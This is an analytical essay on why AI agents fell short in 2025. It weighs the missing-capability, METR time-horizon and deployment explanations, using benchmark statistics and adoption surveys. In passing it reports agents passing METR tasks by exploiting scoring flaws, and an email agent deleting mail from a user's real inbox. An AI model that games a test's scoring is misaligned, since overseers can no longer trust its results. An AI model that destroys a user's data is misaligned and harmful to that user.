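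Patel objected that laboratories do give their models goals, and that some models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because one can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas a system has to learn about the world from experience. Coding agents do not fit this distinction well, because they run a program without knowing what it will do, look at the result and change their plan. However, they do this within a single session, and Sutton's point about the weights still applies.

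By 2026 Sutton was giving language models more credit. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough that amounted to perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. Javed explained that training can't simply be left on because a network that updates all its weights after each new example damages what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users before each update, but that is little help to someone who wants to teach a personal copy.

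To prevent forgetting, Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learning speed, so that learning something new changes a few weights and leaves most of them nearly unchanged. They would also keep adding new, randomly initialized units to the network. Javed thought that engineers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than convert an existing one, because the network has to learn the right speeds along with everything else. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable", and the two hope to show this within a couple of years. If they succeed, that would be strong evidence that continual learning needed a new idea. It would not show that language models were the wrong place to start, since Javed said that the method could be used to train a new one.

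Gary Marcus also rejects the foundation, but for a different reason. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he argued that reliable agents would need "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules and contain a detailed model of the world. He told Newport that the companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

In October 2025 Marcus (2025) cited both Sutton and Karpathy as evidence that opinion was moving his way. All three thought the companies had promised too much, but they favored incompatible remedies. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* against building human knowledge into AI, and he believes that general methods of learning and search have outperformed the older symbolic ones. He also treats reinforcement learning as the basis of intelligence, while Karpathy thinks that people hardly use it for intellectual work and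 wants to keep the language model. Their agreement is some evidence that employee-like agents were not close in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what was missing, because at most one of their remedies can be the one that agents need.

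## The view that unreliability was a stage on a rising trend

If Greenblatt is right that agents fall short of people only by degree, the shortfall should be measurable and should shrink over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published such a measurement since March 2025. It times human experts on a set of tasks, gives agents the same tasks, and calculates the task length, in expert time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of the results, calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon.

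By METR's first estimates, the best public model had a horizon of just under an hour in February 2025 and just under five hours that November. Most jobs include work that takes a person longer than that. On the second view of 2025, agents disappointed mainly because companies offered them as workers when they could complete a morning's work only half the time. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If they kept doubling, agents would become able to do tasks that take a person a day and then a week, and the failures of 2025 would look like those of any technology still being developed.

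METR's chart did much to spread this view. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group behind *AI 2027* called the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who shared the chart often implied, and sometimes wrote, that models might soon replace a large share of office workers, though METR itself claims much less.

### How METR measures a time horizon

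In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained why the measure uses human working time. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models do badly at first and improve until they get nearly everything right, and then researchers write a harder benchmark. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore means comparing scores on different tests. Human working time puts trivial and difficult tasks on one scale.

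Rein also wanted to explain why models that could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems still failed at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. Olympiad problems are hard because few people have the skill to solve them. METR times only people who have the relevant skill, so the times mostly don't reflect how rare that skill is and are closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires. Rein was tentative about this. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may need no more time for it than for multiplying two two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein agreed the worry was fair, but said that factoring out expertise was part of the aim.

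The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to judge from their names which of a few files is most likely to contain a password. People need seconds for it, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, gets it right. A medium-length task is to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest is to repair a scrambled table in which a language model stores its representations of words. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do reasonably well on tasks of this kind. Every task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

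METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work quickly. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.

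Each agent then attempts each task several times. METR's current description gives six runs per task, while METR's statistical review of March 2026 gives eight as typical. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks toward certain failure on very long ones:

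p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, one turns the formula around:

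horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a half-hour task, t / h is a quarter, so its chance of success is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. On an eight-hour task, t / h is 4, so the chance is 1 / 5, or 20%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Because the formula depends on the ratio of t to h, lengthening a task from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten minutes to twenty.

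The result measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a week-long horizon would not be the same as the week without oversight that an interviewer asked Altman about in 2025. METR also warns that its experts are new to each task. It compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, rather than by somebody who has worked on it for a year.

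A 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's results for 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs should have ended in all passes or all failures, but 83% did. Much of what looks like erratic behavior on METR's tasks is therefore a fairly stable division between tasks that an agent can do and tasks that take people just as long but that the agent can't do.

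### From two seconds to sixteen hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and the seven-month doubling time. In January 2026 METR revised the set of tasks as Time Horizon 1.1. It dropped 15 tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on and added 73, for a total of 228. The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals where METR recalculated them in the revision.

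| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not remeasured |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not remeasured |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not remeasured |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min (2.5 to 10 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 7 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
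| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) |

The revised figures date from January 2026, except the one for Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that model's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered the figure in March after finding a mistake in its calculations. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

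By then the agents were nearly too capable for the test to measure. On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the older set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

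METR's estimate of the doubling time has shortened with each revision:

- In March 2025 it was about seven months, from models released since 2019. At that pace horizons grow about 3.3 times in a year.
- In January 2026 the revised tasks gave 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. This is growth of about seven times a year.
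- In November 2026 the estimate was 3.6 months, or about ten times a year.

These figures cover different years, and the choice of starting date affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. With the original tasks, METR's doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. With the revised tasks, the doubling time from 2019 was almost unchanged, while the doubling time from 2024 fell to 89 days. Changing the tasks also produced some of the apparent acceleration. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper.

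Greenblatt had seen signs of acceleration earlier, in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at roughly 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. But he had also taken seriously an argument that much larger-scale reinforcement learning would cause a jump, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by that summer. Laboratories did scale it up, and GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons in 2025 rose faster than before but without a jump, roughly as someone who trusted the trend would have predicted.

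### The old trend and what followed

A trend is more convincing if it predicts results that nobody had when they fitted it. The seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025, when the best public model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. If m is the number of months since that model's release, the old trend implies a horizon of:

60 minutes × 2^(m/7)

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month trend | METR's estimate |
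|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1 h 49 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h 26 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 h | at least 16 h |

The old trend's predictions were too low every time, and by a growing factor. The trend would have reached 16 hours in about June 2027, more than a year after Mythos Preview did. For GPT-5 and the two Opus models, the predictions fall below METR's confidence intervals. The starting point is uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was about an hour and three-quarters, near the top of its interval, the old trend gives almost six hours for February 2026, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. But much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set, and all these models faced largely the same tasks, so those errors should partly cancel when the models are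 compared.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was proved wrong sooner. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalled that in January the long-run trend implied a rise from Opus 4.5's horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which was more than half of that rise, counted in doublings. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there were few of the longest tasks and their times were often guesses.

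This record is some evidence against Sutskever's forecast that current work would peter out, since progress on METR's tasks had not begun to do so a year later. It is weaker evidence against Karpathy's view, because a decade of steady improvement on every front would also produce a rising trend. He disagrees with the trend view about how much of a job the trend measures.

### Whether the numbers can bear the weight

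The most common statistical complaint is that METR has too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the revised set, 31 take people eight hours or more, five take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. In the revision, METR doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, but it has timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than before. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

Because so few tasks are near the top, a handful can change the result a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, which are about 15 percent of the total, the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10 percent for most models. For Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On one of these, repairing the scrambled language model, Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time and Opus 4.6 every time. Anthropic told METR that it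 had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them, and thought it was just good at problems of this type.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had included a "regularization" term, a penalty that grew with the square of the slope β and so made every curve flatter than the data warranted. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through those tasks falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

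Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. The logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a few seconds, but models occasionally do, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

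The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of models good enough to complete them. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR warned against relying on its results. The correction gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks.

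These corrections are large for a single estimate, and they matter to anyone who quotes a horizon of "12 hours" as a fact about Opus 4.6. They affect the trend less. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 36 percent cut, like METR's correction for noise, amounts to a little over two months of progress. The largest combined correction above amounts to about four months, and still leaves Opus 4.6 well above the 3 hours 17 minutes that the old trend implied.

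A reanalysis from the end of November 2026 reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objected that METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. Including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that some experts fail is harder than it appears from the successful times alone. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

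The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task can alter the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggested one that the published data could not rule out: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and correcting for it would make the growth faster. METR's own review found long tasks whose times were overestimated, and correcting those would make the growth slower.

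Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time, and tested the result on families of tasks they had held back. Their version predicted success better on all twelve of their measures. Difficulty rose fairly evenly over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model that has just mastered three-minute tasks is therefore not far from mastering half-hour ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

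This finding affects the account of past progress more than the forecast. Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so that part of the rise overstates how much they had improved. The flat stretch did not inflate the rise from one hour to five hours during 2025. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. METR may therefore be tracking a real and steadily improving ability on its tasks, even where human time is a poor measure of it.

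They were more cautious about tasks beyond the current range. Nobody has shown that difficulty will keep rising evenly once tasks last for days. Models would appear to leap ahead if difficulty levelled off again for a stretch, and to stall if it rose steeply, even if the pace of the underlying research did not change.

Gregory Lewis extended the point about scales in *General capability* (2026), arguing that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Calling capability itself "exponential" therefore describes the chosen scale as much as the capability. Lewis is right about capability in general, but the trend view doesn't need such a unit. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a day's work cares how many hours of work it can handle, whether or not the step from four hours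 to eight is "equal" to the one from two to four. The measure is useful to the manager, however, only if the work resembles METR's tasks.

### What a trend can show about an ability it does not measure

The trend view works best for 2025's results on long programming tasks. It has more trouble explaining failures on short tasks, such as ChatGPT Agent's failure with a drop-down menu, which a horizon measured in hours would not predict. Task length also does not explain the results of the *Remote Labor Index*, where the median project was roughly eleven hours long. An agent with GPT-5's first measured horizon and the slope used in the example above would have about a one-in-six chance of completing a task of that length, but the best agent passed on only one project in forty.

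METR answers that horizons differ between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent could then handle two-hour programming tasks but, at the same time, only a few seconds of clicking through menus. The later rise in scores on desktop tasks fits this account.

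But the answer also weakens the original claim. If every kind of work has its own horizon, a steep trend for software shows only that agents will improve at software, and researchers have to establish the trend for accounting or video editing separately. Some kinds of work may have no such trend. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed. Rein's reason for expecting progress to spread is that the training methods are general, so applying them elsewhere may be largely a commercial matter, but he called this an open question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that horizons on the companies' own research work are far shorter than projections from METR's chart.

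Continual learning is a separate difficulty, because METR's tasks hardly require it. Each run starts afresh, and nobody corrects the agent one day and checks the next whether it retained the correction. The experts who set the human times are newcomers too, so the agent is being compared with a capable person on the first morning of a job. Patel's complaint was about what happens after that. A model could go from one hour to sixteen on METR's scale and still start every session with no more information about his preferences than it had in 2025.

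Long tasks do provide some indirect evidence, however. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that could not retain and use what it had learned would get stuck on such work. If memory within a session were a hard limit, the horizons of successive models should have levelled off at about the length that exhausted it.

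The capabilities said to be missing did not stop the trend in METR's measurements up to tasks of about 16 hours. Either models can get through two working days with notes and long inputs, or METR's tasks require less memory than their length suggests. The first would count against Karpathy's belief that models need something like sleep, at least for work of that length. It would not apply to Patel's example of a video editor who has learned Patel's taste over six months. Six months is about a thousand working hours, or six more doublings from 16, and an editor learns over that time from many separate assignments, with a client's reactions in between.

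*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found it useful for ranking models, but cautions that the resulting horizons summarize success on one benchmark and do not measure a mechanism. Without knowing what mechanism drives the rising trend, one cannot tell from the curve how long the growth will last.

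One proposed cause of the steep growth is that laboratories have moved money into reinforcement learning. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far. If this explanation is correct, though, the steep growth applies to verifiable tasks in particular.

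The methods also changed over the years the line covers. GPT-2 only predicted text, whereas the leading models of 2025 could reason and use tools. METR's series shows no obvious break from this change. Anyone who extends the line therefore assumes that researchers will keep having new ideas at about the same rate, and one of those ideas could be a way for models to learn on the job. Karpathy could be right that agents need several new ideas, and the horizon could keep doubling because researchers find them.

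## The view that the obstacle lay in deployment

The third view is that agents disappointed in 2025 mainly because of the conditions in which they were deployed. They lacked access to firms' systems, the unwritten knowledge that staff rely on, and software built for agents, and few workplaces had reorganized to make use of them. Even an agent that can complete long tasks is of no use to an accountant if it can't open the firm's files. If this view is right, the record of 2025 is weak evidence about the limits of current methods, because the same models might have done much better in workplaces set up for them.

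Some people who hold this view expect software companies to remove the obstacles within a year or two, while others think organizations will take much longer to adapt.

### Problems that a better product could fix

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded to Karpathy's interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He agreed that calling 2025 the year of the agent was at least premature, and that people would be improving agents for a long time. But a decade seemed to him "like an eternity". He thought that, particularly outside coding, missing context and a few specific failings, especially in the details of operating a computer, were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence was. He thought much of this could probably be solved quickly if somebody put in the work. He suggested that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, when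 people would start to get a lot of value from agents in a variety of tasks, with much bigger effects in 2027 and 2028.

In the interview, Patel said that consultants and accountants were not seeing large gains in productivity. Mowshowitz answered "Skill issue", meaning that the users were at fault. He wrote that models could already automate a large part of accounting. If AI didn't help someone make slides faster, he blamed either that person's skill or the "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and instructions. He offered no test of these claims, and in *TheAgentCompany* agents did worse at financial tasks than at programming.

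Patel had also mentioned Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for learning. Matuschak had tried many ways to get language models to write good flashcard questions for spaced repetition, in which a learner reviews material at growing intervals, and none had worked. Mowshowitz did not understand what had gone wrong. The task seemed very doable to him, though he doesn't use spaced repetition himself. This case is awkward for his view because the task is short and involves only text, and the user was an expert who worked hard at it and could supply whatever context he liked.

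Mowshowitz doubted that continual learning was as distinct an ability as Patel and Karpathy believed. He wrote that, in theory, everything can be put into the model's context window, and that engineers had so far made remarkably little effort to imitate human memory this way. A reader replied to the post with an example from the video game *Super Mario*. A player who dies on meeting the first enemy soon learns to jump over it without thinking, and after dozens of such lessons can handle new obstacles. The reader compared a model that relies on its context to an amnesiac who has to consult a book before every decision.

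Mowshowitz conceded more to Karpathy on two points than the phrase "skill issue" implies. He thought the important difference between people and models was how many examples they need to learn something, which is a difference in capability. He had also noticed, as Karpathy had with nanochat, that models keep making the same mistake after a user has told them that the code departs from the usual pattern, so they fail to use context they already have.

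Karpathy and Mowshowitz also read the history of self-driving cars differently. Waymo was giving 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By Mowshowitz's rough estimate, Americans take about 100 million rideshare trips a week, so Waymo's share was still only about 0.25 percent. Karpathy took the small fleets as a sign that the engineering was unfinished. Mowshowitz thought that Waymo's cars already worked very well and that the economics would follow. He expected the growth to go unnoticed until the cars were suddenly everywhere.

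### Organizations that change slowly

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the version of the deployment view in which change comes more slowly, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. Each took decades to change how most people worked.

In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL, and restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years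 because of regulations and safety risks. They don't regard the trials as a fixed obstacle, and they want researchers to ask what stops simulations from replacing part of them. A better model won't be enough for that, since regulators would also have to change their procedures.

The management researcher Kristina McElheran has made a related argument about individual firms. She told MIT Sloan that when a firm innovates in one part of a system, the rest has to keep pace, or "things start to come unglued". By this argument, inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers to AI, as they were to word processors and double-entry bookkeeping.

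The two versions imply different timelines. If the main obstacle is an agent's trouble with menus or a missing connection to a firm's files, a software company can solve the problem once and send the solution to every customer, which is why Mowshowitz could hope for a change within a year. If the main obstacle is the organization, each firm has to divide up its work again, rewrite its procedures and decide who answers for an agent's mistakes. Better models do little to shorten that process. Agents might then be capable of a job years before most employers gave it to them, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade could be about right for adoption in offices even if the technology was ready sooner.

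But Kapoor and colleagues don't attribute everything to deployment. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

### How many people and firms used AI in 2026

Surveys of AI use should help show how far deployment has gone. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a two-year study by Gallup and two partners, which found that 28 percent of American employees used AI at least weekly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they had spent less time searching and writing since starting to use AI at work, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

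The benefits were very uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Only 9 percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels. The bureau questions one panel every two weeks, so it reaches each business every twelve weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report a response rate of about 10 percent for the months when the bureau added detailed questions on AI, which still gave them responses from about 117,000 businesses.

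Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that measure, use rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) noted in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to between 17 and 18 percent, which is not evidence of growth because the wording had changed. Under the new wording, the share grew from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's figures. Later results may not be comparable, because since 19 October the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", following an executive order, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super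 Intelligence”*.

The national figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with 30,000. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but they employed 32 percent of workers, according to the working paper by Bonney and colleagues. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help staff with their tasks. Tabarrok adds that 95.7 percent of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their total employment, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2 percent a decrease.

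For its 2026 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June and weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that more than a third of them worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the sample is very different from the Census Bureau's. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) reported that 80 percent of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier.

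McKinsey also found that the share of large organizations scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. This only partly supports Mowshowitz's hope for 2026. The 6 percent of respondents who reported the largest effects on profit tended to work for organizations that had redesigned their workflows around AI, as one would expect if the slower version of the deployment view were right. But firms that are already doing well may find it easier to pay for a redesign, and McKinsey has a financial interest in the finding because it sells advice on such redesigns.

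*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Why low adoption fits all three views

Apart from McKinsey's questions on agents, these surveys count the use of almost any kind of AI. The Census Bureau's old and new questions both listed voice recognition as an example, so a firm could answer yes without having used an agent. Even a perfect count of agents would not settle the main dispute, because all three views predict low adoption in 2025 and 2026.

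If agents lack capabilities that jobs require, firms will confine AI to a few functions and use it to help their staff, as most did. If agents are unreliable now but improving, firms will buy more as the products get better, and any survey will show adoption still in progress. If the obstacle is deployment, workers will save time while profits stay flat, because firms have not reorganized to use the hours saved.

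The reasons people give for not using AI are ambiguous too. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use it in the next six months, about 63 percent told the Census Bureau that it was not applicable to them, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. About 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge, a similar share cited privacy or security, and 7 percent cited cost. "Not applicable" may be right for a roofer, but an accountant who gives that answer may never have tried the tools, or may have tried them and found that they failed. Objections to AI on principle are clearer evidence that something besides capability matters. Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* cites Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security.

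Firm size is more informative, because large and small firms can buy the same models. If bureaucratic inertia were the main barrier, small firms should have adopted AI first. In Willison's chart of the October figures, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Part of the gap comes from how the survey counts users, since a large firm qualifies if any one of its departments uses AI. But *Who Adopts AI?* (2026), a study of Danish firms, also found that adoption depended mainly on firms' capacity. The evidence therefore suggests that firms were held back more by a shortage of expertise and resources than by reluctance, though either would be a deployment problem.

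The pace of adoption also gives this view some support. The Census Bureau's figure rose by about two-fifths in eleven months, while METR's estimate of the longest time horizon roughly tripled in half that time, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this gap between what models can do and what firms do with them. Karpathy would expect it too, if METR's tasks leave out much of what a job requires.

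### Whether slow deployment is itself a sign of a missing capability

Patel rejected the distinction between the two explanations. In his December 2025 essay, he called talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argued that a system that learned like a new employee would need very little integration work, because it would do most of that work itself.

Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that building a separate training process for every small task of this kind would not be worthwhile. People are valuable, he argued, because they can learn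 such tasks from a few remarks.

Patel quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join a new economy immediately, and said that an AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thought an AGI would be easier to bring into a company than a person, because it could read all of the company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers also can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but they would already know how well a copy of a proven model works. If models were this capable, he wrote, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He put the laboratories' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of the expected level.

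The revenue figure is the weakest part of the argument. Rival laboratories sell similar models, and competition pushes prices toward the cost of running them, which could be far below a human wage. Patel himself expects competition to stay fierce.

His point about learning is much harder to answer, and it bears directly on Mowshowitz's claim that agents mainly lacked context. New employees also lack context, but they get it by asking questions, watching colleagues and remembering the answers. If an agent fails unless engineers collect the context for it, the failure can be described as either poor deployment or an inability to learn on the job.

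But human hires also depend on access, training and trust. Even a quick learner can't read the payroll until someone gives them an account. Employers use references, probation periods, contracts and insurance to help them decide how far to rely on a person, and have had to improvise equivalents for agents. Even Byrnes's immigrants often have to wait, since a surgeon who moves abroad usually needs a new license before operating. A trial of one copy of an agent also doesn't settle how another copy will behave in a different office, and any flaw in the model is present in every copy. Yue's email agent had passed its trial on a small inbox before it began deleting mail from the real one.

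This reply can explain why even a very capable agent would start slowly, but not why an agent that already has access would fail to improve. Patel gave his models the transcripts and told them what he wanted, without needing a committee's approval. Probation works for people largely because they respond to correction, so an employer can give them more responsibility as they learn. An agent that forgets its corrections can't earn trust in the same way, and some of what looks like institutional caution may be a reasonable response to that.

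A fairer test would give an agent the accounts, the manager and the three months that a new employee gets, and measure whether it needed less supervision by the end. If it did, and most firms still refused to use it, the firms would be responsible for the delay. Adoption surveys can't show this, because they record whether a firm uses AI, not whether the AI gets better at working there.

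## Why agents fail on long tasks

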